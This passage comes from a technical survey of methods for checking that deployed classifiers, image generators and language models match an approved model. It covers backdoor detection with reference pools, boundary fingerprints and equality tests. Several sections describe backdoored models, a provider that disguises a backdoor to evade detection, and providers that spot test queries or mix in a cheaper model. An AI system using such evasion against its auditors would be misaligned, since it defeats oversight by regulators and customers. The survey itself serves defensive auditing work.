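They then train a small image-generating network until its output produces signals close to ĥ. They make ten images per class this way and keep those that the model assigns to the intended class with a probability of at least 0.5. In one model with a fruit backdoor, the images for "horse" looked like fruit. Clean models should respond to such images very differently, which raises the suspect model's score.

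The simpler options are to use ordinary test images, or test images altered to mislead the suspect model. Inversion and the altered images both require the model's gradients, so the authority needs the finished model, not just answers from a service. Ordinary test images require only the logits, but many services return probabilities instead. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the angle between two lists of logits, so the authority couldn't calculate this distance exactly from probabilities.

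### How well the pool separated the models

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. Each pool had 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, and each poisoned model had a backdoor in a single class. Berta and colleagues classified each model using a threshold set from the other 27. The next table shows how many of the 28 they classified correctly, compared with about 14 for guessing.

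| Data and training | Inverted images | Altered test images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened up to 4 levels | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened up to 8 levels | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Imagenette, hardened up to 4 levels | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| Imagenette, hardened up to 8 levels | 26 | 26 | 26 |

The hardened models were trained on images with each pixel changed by up to 4 or 8 of 255 brightness levels. Even a perfect result on 28 models is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 90%, the lower end of Berta and colleagues' 95% confidence interval.

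They recommend that the authority request this hardening, known as adversarial training, but don't establish why it helps. One possibility is that it makes honestly trained models more alike, so a poisoned one stands out. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) only partly supports this, finding that the predictions of more strongly hardened models agreed more on inverted images but less on ordinary ones. In the table's CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, hardening helped with test images but not with inverted ones. However, the two studies made their inverted images differently, and Klabunde and colleagues compared predictions rather than the angles between logits.

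Extra data may also have contributed to the CIFAR-10 improvement. For the hardened pools, Berta and colleagues added a million generated images to the clean data and another million to the collection they drew the backdoor images from. They didn't do this for Imagenette, where hardening up to 4 levels still led to one to four more correct classifications. So hardening probably helps, but pools of 28 models are too small to show how much.

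Other networks gave mixed results. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, test images separated all 28 models for both a larger ResNet and a vision transformer, and 26 for ConvNeXt V2. Inverted images identified only 17 of the ConvNeXt models correctly. On a face-recognition task with 100 people, inverted images did barely better than guessing, and the best set of images gave 24 correct answers. The authority can choose the task and the network, so it can try several combinations on its own pool before approaching a provider.

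### A threshold from a few clean models

Berta and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. J is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for guessing. If a range of thresholds is equally good, they take the middle of it.

Suppose an authority trains five clean models with scores between 0.10 and 0.15, and five poisoned ones with scores of 0.23 or more. Any threshold between 0.15 and 0.23 separates the two groups. The authority chooses the midpoint, 0.19, and flags a provider's model that scores 0.20. If the clean models had been trained from five other random starts, their highest score might have been 0.21. The threshold would then be 0.22, and the same provider's model would pass.

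Such accidents matter a lot in a small pool. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a result that lets us calculate how much, whatever the distribution of scores. If the authority sets its threshold at the highest of n clean scores, it will falsely accuse an honest provider with probability 1/(n + 1), averaged over pools. The false-alarm rate varies from pool to pool, and the chance that it exceeds r is (1 − r)^n.

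| Clean models | Average false-alarm rate | Rate exceeded by one pool in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1% |

These figures are exact only if the authority measures distances against one group of clean models and sets the threshold with another. If the distances for clean and poisoned models don't overlap, setting the threshold in the middle of the gap makes false alarms rarer. How much rarer depends on which backdoors the authority put in its pool.

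False alarms add up if the authority makes many purchases. If a provider poisons one job in 20, the authority needs 59 purchases for a 95% chance of receiving at least one poisoned model. If it sets its threshold at the highest of 14 clean scores, it should expect almost four false alarms among the unpoisoned models.

Berta and colleagues tried pools with between 2 and 40 models of each kind and found little improvement beyond the smallest sizes. But they averaged the results over 500 random pools, which hides any that performed unusually badly. Their test set also had only ten clean models, so a single false alarm is a rate of 10%, and the test gives little evidence about whether a larger pool would reduce the false alarm rate from 7% to 2%.

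Medical researchers have seen the same problem with Youden's J. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew repeated samples of 100 people from a much larger dataset. The best cutoff was 8 points in the full data but ranged from 2 to 21 in the samples. On average, the samples overstated the share of depression cases detected by 6.4 percentage points. The scores of people with and without depression overlap a good deal, so thresholds for well-separated models should vary less.

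Berta and colleagues avoid some of this bias by leaving each model out when they set its threshold. But they chose their distance and the standard deviation after comparing 100 combinations of settings on four of the same pools, so their results on those pools may look slightly too good.

### A provider that knows the test

A provider that knows the method can try to hide its backdoor. Berta and colleagues simulated such a provider, which trains a clean model and then trains a poisoned copy to imitate the clean model's logits on the clean training images. Giving more weight to imitation hides the backdoor better but makes it work less reliably.

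Inverted images were the most reliable choice here, presumably because the provider disguises the model only on images like the training data, and inversion searches outside that range. In one test, the provider had 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of them disguised. With a pool of 28 reference models, inverted images gave the right answer for 84% of the provider's models on average, compared with about 70% for test images. Enlarging the pool to 180 models raised the result for inverted images only to 86%.

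A provider might also imitate the clean model on unusual images. Berta and colleagues concede that someone may find a better attack. They tried the disguise only on hardened models, so it isn't clear how much hardening helps against it. A provider that suspects a customer is a mystery shopper can also train that customer's model honestly.

### What the authority has to know and pay for

The authority needs the training data and the complete training recipe, so it can't use the method on a service built with the provider's private data. In mystery shopping, the authority supplies both, but it tests a model that nobody will deploy. To check a classifier already in use, it would have to persuade the developer to share the data and the recipe, which may be harder to get than a copy of the weights.

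Berta and colleagues estimate that training the pool takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model. Hardening up to 4 levels takes three extra passes through the network for each ordinary training step, so training 28 models takes roughly as much computation as training 112 ordinary ones. The authority can reuse the pool for as long as the task stays secret. Earlier detectors needed far more models. MNTD, introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models, and needs several thousand reference models according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) also uses clean and backdoored reference models, but is designed for suspect models that the verifier can only query.

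*Lie Detector* (2025) avoids the need for a pool by comparing models that two providers trained independently for the same task. This spares the authority most of the computing, but a difference between the two models doesn't by itself show whether the difference is larger than normal variation, or which provider cheated.

Tolerating that variation also limits what a pool can detect. A small modification may go unnoticed because it changes a model less than a new random start would. A provider that trains for fewer rounds than agreed can also trigger an alarm without adding a backdoor. Berta and colleagues point out that shortened training harms the customer too, so an authority may want to know about it, but it can't treat the alarm as proof of a backdoor.

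Honest training can also produce a flawed model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" trojans. These are exploitable shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. If training on the agreed dataset gives every clean model in the pool the same shortcut, a provider's model that has it will look normal.

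## Boundary-intersection fingerprints and the case for asking for the weights

Bai and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting (IBSF) that PublicCheck would be unnecessary if somebody with the original model's weights could make the fingerprint samples. The model's owner, or someone the owner trusts with the model, can make the samples using the gradients, so nobody has to design them through queries. A trusted third party then receives only the images and labels, not the weights.

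Bai and colleagues add that a verifier who can only query a model can't rule out that somebody has already altered it, in which case the stored labels are wrong from the start. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) also assume full access to the weights at the design stage in *RESF*, a related method for language models, because the owner makes the samples.

### When nobody with the weights will help

The argument works well when the developer is the one worried about tampering. A developer that rents space on a cloud server but distrusts the cloud firm already has the weights, and it has good reason to make its samples as sensitive as possible.

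Wang and colleagues instead consider resellers who never see inside the model, customers who receive it encrypted, and buyers with very few training samples. The resellers and customers may have a copy of the original that they can run but not inspect. They could ask the developer for samples, but the developer may have gone out of business or may have no obligation to help after the sale. PublicCheck's few-sample design lets them make their own samples if their copy returns class probabilities.

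If the developer also runs the service, a regulator can't rely on the developer's reference samples, because the developer is the party being checked. A developer that plans to switch to a compressed version of the model can choose images that both versions label the same way. The regulator therefore has to make its own samples, and if the developer will provide only a sealed copy of the original, the regulator has to search for them by querying that copy.

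The warning about altered models concerns where the verifier's copy came from, not access to gradients. A developer can hand over the wrong weights file as easily as the wrong sealed program. In either case, the verifier can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the auditor recorded at approval. This hash is useful, unlike one the provider computes, because the verifier will run the same file it hashed.

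The warning applies in full to a verifier that can reach only the public service. Samples made from the service can show whether it has changed since they were made, but not whether it was running the approved model at the time. That may be enough for a customer who tested the service on the same day and wants to know whether the results still hold, though not for a regulator enforcing an approval.

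Limited-knowledge design is useful to verifiers who have a trustworthy copy of the classifier but cannot inspect its weights, and who cannot get trustworthy samples from anyone who can. This is a narrower group than all verifiers who lack the weights. How much they lose by designing samples without the weights depends on how much better the samples would be with them.

### Where several classes meet

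PublicCheck looks for a boundary between two classes, while IBSF looks for points where K classes are almost equally likely. The more classes tie, the more likely a random shift in the boundary is to change the label. The same reasoning favours Yin and colleagues' samples.

To find such a place, the designer starts from a genuine image and picks K classes, by default the K that the model already considers most likely. If p_i is the probability of class i, IBSF maximises the partial entropy

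H_K = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where the sum covers only the chosen K classes. With K = 3 and natural logarithms, an image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03 scores 0.37. An even split between two classes scores 0.69, and one between three scores 1.10. The designer raises H_K by adjusting the pixels step by step within a distance limit, as in the search for sensitive samples.

Bai and colleagues say that this search makes the chosen classes equally likely and leaves the others close to zero. That is correct for K ≥ 3, the range for which Hoque and colleagues describe the probabilities as approaching 1/K. It isn't quite right for K = 2, because −p log p is largest at p ≈ 0.37, so the best score gives each chosen class about 37% and leaves about 26% for the rest. This does little harm, since the two chosen classes still tie for the highest probability.

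Yin and colleagues always aim for a tie between all the classes, whereas IBSF lets the designer choose the number of tied classes, K. Ten classes form only one group of ten, but 45 pairs and 210 groups of four. Bai and colleagues see this as a reason to sometimes use a smaller K, since the samples can then cover more parts of the boundary.

### A proof that doesn't measure change

Bai and colleagues also offer a proof that sensitivity grows with K. Let y_i be the probability of class i before a modification and y_i + Δ_i the probability afterwards. They define the sensitivity of an image as the average cross-entropy between the two lists, which is

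C = −Σ (y_i + E[Δ_i]) log y_i,

where E[Δ_i] is the average change over all the modifications that might happen. They then assume that modifications push the boundary in every direction equally often, so that each E[Δ_i] is zero. This leaves −Σ y_i log y_i, the ordinary entropy of the original probabilities. At a K-way tie it equals log K, which increases with K.

But C also equals log K when nothing changes, that is, when every Δ_i is zero. Cross-entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in the second list and the difference between the two lists, and the proof keeps only the uncertainty. It shows that a model is more undecided at a ten-way tie than at a two-way tie, which is true by definition.

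Subtracting the value for the unchanged model doesn't easily repair the proof. *Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues), the abstract for the conference poster, describes sensitivity as the *change* in cross-entropy loss that tampering causes. If that means C minus its value without tampering, the difference is −Σ E[Δ_i] log y_i, which is zero for every image and every K under the assumption that every E[Δ_i] is zero.

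A measure that does register change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is cross-entropy with the uncertainty taken out. It is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose a modification adds a small, independent random amount with variance τ² to the logit of each tied class. The expected divergence is then approximately

(τ²/2) × (1 − 1/K).

This grows with K, but much more slowly than log K. From two classes to ten, it increases by a factor of 1.8, while log K increases by a factor of 3.3. The chance that the label changes also follows 1 − 1/K, since each of the K classes is equally likely to score highest after a random push.

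One of Bai and colleagues' experiments fits this well. They lightly retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the rate at which a single sample detected the change rose from 35.7% at K = 2 to 65.2% at K = 10, a factor of 1.83. A single comparison can agree by luck, and real modifications don't push the logits independently. Still, there is sound reason to expect ties between more classes to help, and reason to expect the benefit to level off. Most of the possible gain comes before K reaches ten.

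The same research group seems to have doubted the theory of boundary methods. In the conference abstract for SDBF, their 2025 method, Bai and colleagues call the existing methods "conceptual", so the case for IBSF rests on its experiments.

### IBSF against PublicCheck and sensitive samples

Bai and colleagues compared IBSF with PublicCheck and with the sensitive samples of He and colleagues on three datasets, using a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network for the German traffic signs (GTSRB), and DenseNet121 for ImageNet. They made ten modified models for each kind of modification. For each method, they drew samples at random from a pool of 1,000 and repeated the draw 100 times per model.

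They give most of the detection rates only in graphs, but describe the main differences in words.

| Modification | How they made it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | Gave one training image a wrong label and retrained only the last layer | Hard for PublicCheck and sensitive samples. With one sample, IBSF at K = 10 had a detection rate 132% higher than PublicCheck's on CIFAR-10, 89% higher on GTSRB and 47% higher on ImageNet |
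| Degradation | Gave one training image a wrong label and retrained every layer | Also hard for the two older methods, which sometimes missed it even with five samples |
| Trojan backdoor | Added a trigger that strongly affects the last layer | With one sample, IBSF at K = 2 was 3.7% below sensitive samples on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% below on GTSRB. At K = 10 it was up to 16.7% and 18.5% above |
| BadNets backdoor, pruning, flipped bit | Put a trigger on a tenth of the training images; removed 20% of the network; reversed the single most damaging bit | Easier for all three methods |

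For the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, these figures imply a single-sample detection rate of about 28% for PublicCheck. If samples respond independently, PublicCheck needs ten samples for 95% detection and IBSF at K = 10 needs three. IBSF reduces the number of samples much more here than on backdoors or pruning, where a few PublicCheck samples are already enough.

Bai and colleagues report that IBSF with five samples detected every modification on all three datasets once K was large enough. This doesn't quite fit the single-sample detection rate of 65.2%, which should produce at least five misses in 1,000 tests when five samples are drawn at random, as theirs were. The mismatch hardly affects a verifier's plans, but the small number of test models is a more serious limit. Each result depends on ten modified models, and even if a method catches all ten, its true detection rate for that kind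 of modification could be as low as 74% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Bai and colleagues tested PublicCheck in roughly the setting it was designed for. They let it query the original model and used its default settings, and their description matches the few-sample design. But they gave it far more than a few images. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they trained its autoencoders on the datasets' training sets, whereas Wang and colleagues set aside only 20% of each dataset. For ImageNet, Bai and colleagues used an autoencoder already trained by other researchers. So a shortage of data doesn't explain why PublicCheck did worse, and a verifier with less data might see a larger gap.

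The default settings may have put PublicCheck at a disadvantage, though. Bai and colleagues don't mention trying a smaller noise scale, which had raised the single-sample rate in Wang and colleagues' own tests.

On ImageNet, IBSF's pixel changes were almost invisible, while PublicCheck's autoencoder sometimes altered the content of a picture, in one case distorting a wolf's eye. This is evidence that PublicCheck does not always achieve its aim of producing natural variations, at least on varied photographs, but the comparison consists of only a few example pictures.

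IBSF was also the fastest of the three. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, making one sample took 3.9 seconds with IBSF, 17.1 with PublicCheck and 141.4 with sensitive samples. For a large vision transformer with 306.5 million weights, the times were 8.4, 18.1 and 193.2 seconds. IBSF differentiates the model once at each step, while the search for sensitive samples has to do it twice. A designer who has the weights therefore has little reason to choose either of the older methods for speed.

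### Does the gain come from the weights?

With one sample and K = 2, IBSF did about as well as PublicCheck. Bai and colleagues attribute this to both methods placing images near a boundary between two classes. IBSF did clearly better only when K increased, so much of its advantage comes from placing its images better, and only some from the gradients themselves.

A verifier without the weights might also be able to search for fingerprints near boundary intersections. The partial entropy depends only on class probabilities, so PublicCheck's few-sample search could maximise it in place of its usual loss, by trying random changes to the latent code and moving towards the ones that score higher. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues test this combination.

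Finding a tie among more than two classes would be harder than the usual search. A tie among K classes must satisfy K − 1 conditions at once, because the first class must be as likely as the second, the second as likely as the third, and so on. The designer therefore generally needs at least K − 1 adjustable numbers. A full image has thousands of pixel values, but the latent code for a handwritten digit has only 10 or 20 numbers. A ten-way tie would use up nine of them, and the resulting image might no longer look like a digit. A three-way or four-way tie is a more realistic goal, and by the 1 − 1/K rule it would raise the chance of a label change from 50% to 67% or 75%.

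The search is even harder if the verifier sees only labels. Bisection finds a boundary between two classes, but the verifier would then have to follow that boundary, repeating the bisection along the way, until a third class appeared. The number of queries would grow quickly with K.

### MiSentry and its modified copies

A tie is useful when the designer has no idea which way a modification will push the boundary. MiSentry, which Chaoxiang He, Bai and others presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2024, tries to learn this in advance. The designer modifies the original model in many ways and searches for images on which the copies disagree with it. In simplified form, the search maximises

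(1/M) Σ_m D(f(x), f_m(x)),

where f is the original model, f_1 to f_M are the modified copies, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. According to Hoque and colleagues, the search also keeps the entropy of the original's answer within a range taken from genuine images, so that the samples don't stand out as unusually uncertain. It uses meta-learning, a family of training methods meant to produce results that carry over to new cases.

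PublicCheck's substitute design uses a similar idea, but it compares a stand-in for the original with an attacked version of that stand-in, while MiSentry uses the original itself and a collection of copies. If most modifications move part of the boundary in the same direction, an image just in front of it will change label nearly every time, whereas a random push changes the label of an image at a two-way tie only 50% of the time. But if the provider's change moves the boundary the other way, the image's label may never change.

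The choice of copies therefore matters a great deal. CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, the software released with MiSentry, can retrain all of a network's layers or only the last ones, prune or quantize it, add backdoors, and distil it by training a new model to imitate its answers. It can also remove the effect of chosen training data ("unlearning") and update the network with new data (online learning). A designer can include copies made with some of these modifications in the collection and test the samples on others.

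*CREDIT* (2026) describes an outside test of MiSentry for a different purpose, recognising imitations trained on the original model's answers to queries. Across four kinds of network, MiSentry scored between 47.3 and 61.4, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of imitations from unrelated models. Those scores are too low for a developer to prove theft, but they are mildly encouraging for an integrity check, which should fail a provider that replaces the original with an imitation. However, they don't show how often an imitation's labels differ from the original's.

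### SDBF and steep boundaries

Bai and colleagues combine the two main ideas, gradients with respect to the weights and nearness to a boundary, in SDBF (steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting). It also checks models by top-1 labels alone. Hoque and colleagues give its objective as minimising

var(z) − λ‖z‖,

where z is the list of logits for the K highest-scoring classes and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The variance is zero when the K classes tie. The second term favours large logits, which often go with strong signals inside the network.

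Suppose the last layer receives one signal, h, and computes a score of h + 0.1 for class A and h for class B. Somebody then lowers A's weight on h from 1 to 0.99.

| Signal h | Logits before | Probability of A before | Logits after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 and 2 | 52.5% | 2.08 and 2 | A, then A |
| 20 | 20.1 and 20 | 52.5% | 19.9 and 20 | A, then B |

The two images have identical probabilities, so IBSF ranks them equally. SDBF ranks the second higher, because the same change in a weight has ten times the effect on its logits. The sensitivity measure of He and colleagues also rises with the strength of these signals, but it is slower to maximise, and the size of the logits is a faster substitute.

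Logit size is an imperfect indicator of a model's sensitivity. Adding 100 to the score of every class makes all the logits much larger without changing any probability or making the model more sensitive. How well SDBF works may therefore depend on how a particular network arranges its scores.

SDBF also has a rule for spreading the samples over different parts of the boundary, much as He and colleagues choose samples that activate different neurons. In a test on two hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, SDBF did slightly worse at K = 2 but remained effective at higher values of K. Bai and colleagues suggest that hardening smooths the boundaries between pairs of classes more than the places where several classes meet.

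### One sample per method on ImageNet

The SDBF experiments tested all five methods against nine modifications on ImageNet. The table shows how often a single sample detected each of seven modifications, and the last row averages all nine.

| Modification | Sensitive samples | PublicCheck | IBSF, K = 2 | IBSF, K = 10 | MiSentry | SDBF, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer lightly retrained | 35.4% | 42.5% | 56.3% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 91.4% |
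| Unlearning | 43.1% | 59.4% | 68.8% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| Online learning | 56.8% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 90.5% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 82.4% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 89.8% | 93.3% |
| Pruning | 72.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Different architecture | 82.6% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| Average of all nine | 64.4% | 72.3% | 78.4% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

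The average is about 6 points higher for IBSF at K = 2 than for PublicCheck, and it rises another 13 points when IBSF goes from two classes to ten. This supports the view that the choice of target matters more than the gradients, though the two methods have other differences, such as PublicCheck's use of an autoencoder.

Having the weights helps most with the modifications that change the model least. By the independence formula, PublicCheck needs six samples to detect a lightly retrained last layer with 95% probability, while IBSF at K = 10, MiSentry and SDBF each need two. For quantization, PublicCheck and SDBF both need two, so a verifier worried only about compression gains very little from having the weights.

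SDBF beats IBSF by only 2.3 points on average at K = 10. At K = 2 the difference is 4.5 points, so steepness seems to help most when few classes tie. A designer who already uses ten-way ties would save at most about one query per check by switching to SDBF.

### The same methods in another laboratory

IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF, and the comparisons that favour them, come from overlapping teams. Hoque and colleagues provide an independent comparison. On the 270 modified models behind their PublicCheck figures, they estimated how much more often each method's samples changed label than ordinary images did. Ordinary images changed label 7.1% of the time, so adding 7.1 percentage points to each estimate gives that method's overall rate.

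| Method | What the designer uses | Gain over ordinary images | Labels changed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Weights | 42.3 points | 49.4% |
| IBSF | Weights | 38.7 points | 45.8% |
| PublicCheck | Queries with scores | 22.3 points | 29.4% |
| MiSentry | Weights and modified copies | 13.7 points | 20.8% |
| Sensitive samples | Weights | 5.9 points | 13.0% |

SDBF and IBSF again do better than PublicCheck, and their samples change label more than one and a half times as often. All the rates are far lower than on ImageNet in the SDBF experiments, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a detection rate measured on one set of models holds for another. The averages also don't show how the gain varies with the type of modification. It would be most useful for detecting a lightly retrained last layer, where PublicCheck's samples seldom changed label, and least useful for detecting quantization.

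MiSentry's result is the most surprising, because it beat PublicCheck by almost 18 points in the SDBF experiments but trails it by more than 8 here. The modified copies may have been less like the models in the test, or the two groups may have used different settings. The limit on entropy could also be responsible, since it stops the search from reaching the many-way ties that help IBSF. When Hoque and colleagues tightened that limit, the samples became harder for a provider to recognise, but sensitivity fell or the search succeeded less often.

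Two of the four methods that use the weights therefore did worse than the one that uses only queries. A verifier that obtains the weights and makes sensitive samples by the original method may do worse than one that runs PublicCheck on a sealed copy.

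## Stored outputs and reference copies in checks of generative services

A verifier can label new test inputs at any time if it has a sealed copy of the original model. Otherwise, it has only the outputs it recorded at approval. Researchers have recently tried both approaches to checking image generators and language models.

Generative services are harder to check than classifiers in one respect. They usually draw their answers at random, so the same prompt can produce a different picture or sentence even if nobody has changed the model. The verifier therefore has to compare answers statistically and accept some false alarms. But each answer gives the verifier much more information. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000 numbers, while a classifier with ten classes returns one of ten labels.

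### Recognising a generator from its pictures

In *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026), the auditor keeps only outputs from the approved generator. While the provider is still cooperating, the auditor collects 100,000 pictures to train a network and another 10,000 to set a threshold. It never sees real photographs, pictures from other generators or the approved generator's weights. Later, it judges whether a single picture from the service could have come from the approved generator.

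The network processes patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Its first layer predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the pixel's real value. If the neighbours are all 100 and the pixel is 103, this leaves −3. The subtraction removes most of what the picture shows and leaves the faint regularities that a generator adds to everything it makes. The network gives each patch a suspicion score, and the picture's score is the average of its ten highest-scoring patches. The auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of the 10,000 held-out pictures exceed it.

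A network trained only on approved pictures could learn to approve everything. Yao and Juarez therefore make suspicious examples by altering approved pictures. They slightly change some patches in whatever way makes the network most likely to approve them, and they blur, crop, compress or add noise to whole pictures. When trained without these examples, the network detected 10% or less of the pictures from swapped generators in every group of tests.

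The full method did much better. The next table gives its detection rates for a single picture at a 1% false-alarm rate. StyleGAN generates faces, and Stable Diffusion is a family of models that turn text into pictures by removing noise in steps.

| What the provider does | Pictures detected |
|---|---|
| Swaps in a generator from another family | 99.4% |
| Swaps one StyleGAN model for another with different training | 96.4% |
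| Swaps one version of Stable Diffusion for another | 92.6% |
| Stores the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 4 bits | 98.3% |
| Stores them in 6 bits | 86.4% |
| Cuts the number of steps from 20 to 5 | 98.3% |
| Cuts the number of steps from 20 to 10 | 80.9% |

None of the six existing methods in the comparison averaged above 18.4% in any group of swaps. Most of the pictures FARE misses come from mild changes, which may also tempt providers most. For example, halving the number of steps should save nearly half the computation, and customers may not notice.

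A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for an auditor who checks many pictures, since checking 100 from an honest service gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.1% cuts detection of swapped Stable Diffusion versions to 62.4%, but averaging the scores of five pictures raises detection to 98.3%. Yao and Juarez haven't shown that averaging helps as much with compression or fewer steps. Even with 10,000 pictures, the true false-alarm rate for a target of 0.1% could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.17%.

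With FARE, the auditor can judge any picture the service returns, so it can send ordinary prompts that don't look like a test. No classifier check can do this, because a label doesn't show which network produced it. A stored label is therefore useful only if the verifier sends the same input again.

Someone verifying a classifier could still store the labels of ordinary images instead of specially made ones. At the rates Hoque and colleagues measured, detecting a retrained last layer with 95% probability would take at least about 1,250 ordinary images, compared with at least 121 PublicCheck samples. At $1 per 1,000 queries, 1,250 queries would cost $1.25, and the ordinary images look like those any customer might send.

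### Comparing two collections of text

An older method for language models, described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference. It then tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If P is the reference and Q is the service, the distance between them is

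MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q).

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose a prompt is a request for a colour and every answer is one token long. The reference model returns "red" and "blue" equally often, while the service returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" otherwise. Two reference answers match 50% of the time, two service answers match 82% of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 50% of the time. The distance is 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. A single answer could not reveal the difference, because both models can return either colour.

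To find out whether chance could explain the distance, the verifier can repeatedly mix the two collections, split them at random and recalculate the distance. It raises an alarm if the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. Across several language models from 2023 and 2024, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights alone. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but caught some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

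The reference answers can come from a copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date, so a verifier can run this test from stored outputs. The test needs about 250 answers, compared with FARE's 110,000 pictures, but those answers cover only the prompts that the verifier chose in advance.

A verifier with a reference copy of the model can use new prompts every time, but the copy has to return probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them using the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely, so a build-up of ranks at one end reveals a change. PublicCheck's few-sample search also requires a copy that returns probabilities.

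A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same input, so one stored label can replace many stored answers. The reference copy is therefore useful mainly for making new samples.

### What the queries miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried several query-based tests on providers that cut costs. They trained text classifiers to distinguish each of four language models from its 8-bit version. Their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, and guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier had distinguished one language model from another with about 98% accuracy. Asking the models about their size or precision didn't help either, since fewer than 5% of their answers were reliable.

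Cai and colleagues also got worse results from the MMD test. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually not much more often than it would raise a false alarm. This is far below the median of 77.4%, even though both groups used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. The median also covers watermarked models and 4-bit weights, which may explain part of the difference.

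A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some queries to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a 70-billion-parameter model's answers with answers from its 8-bit version, the MMD test did no better than chance.

This trick works less well against a classifier check. Suppose a modified classifier changes the labels of half the fingerprint samples, and the provider uses it for 20% of queries. Each query then has a 10% chance of returning a changed label, so the verifier needs 29 queries for 95% detection, instead of the five needed if the modified classifier answered every query. That is still few, because one changed label is enough to detect the modification. The verifier can also send the same sample repeatedly, which doesn't require the original model. If the label varies, more than one model is probably answering.

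Neither kind of check works if the provider recognises the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that spots well-known benchmark prompts and answers them with the genuine model, but answers other prompts with a cheaper one. A provider that recognises fingerprint samples can do the same. Token probabilities give stronger evidence than text alone, but many services don't return them, and some have withdrawn such information after researchers found ways to exploit it.

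### Choosing the queries with a copy at hand

*Trust from afar* (2026) examines how many queries it takes to distinguish a trusted copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from altered versions. These include models that were further trained, compressed or backdoored, and a service that adapts its answers to the test. The choice of queries mattered more than the kind of alteration. A single mixed challenge exposed a service that switched between models, though the service could pass challenges made of repeated tokens. One backdoor passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single query designed around its trigger revealed it.

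The backdoor result depends on the verifier knowing something about the trigger, which it often won't. A copy is most useful in that case, because if someone discovers a new kind of trigger a year after approval, the verifier can try it on both the copy and the service and compare their answers. Stored answers would allow this comparison only if the verifier had happened to include the trigger in its questions at approval.

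The evidence from classifiers only partly supports the finding. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, PublicCheck samples changed label more often than ordinary images under every modification, but the rate at which they changed still varied by a factor of 21 between modifications. The modification matters less with better samples. On ImageNet, SDBF's detection rates varied far less between modifications than those of sensitive samples.

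No choice of queries can rule out that a provider switches to the approved model for the test. *Trust from afar* reaches the same conclusion and proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof that ties each answer to a particular model.

### When the provider is allowed to change something

All these tests look for differences from a reference, but some differences are legitimate. Gao, Liang and Guestrin allowed for differences in numerical precision when they tested 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, and 11 services met that condition.

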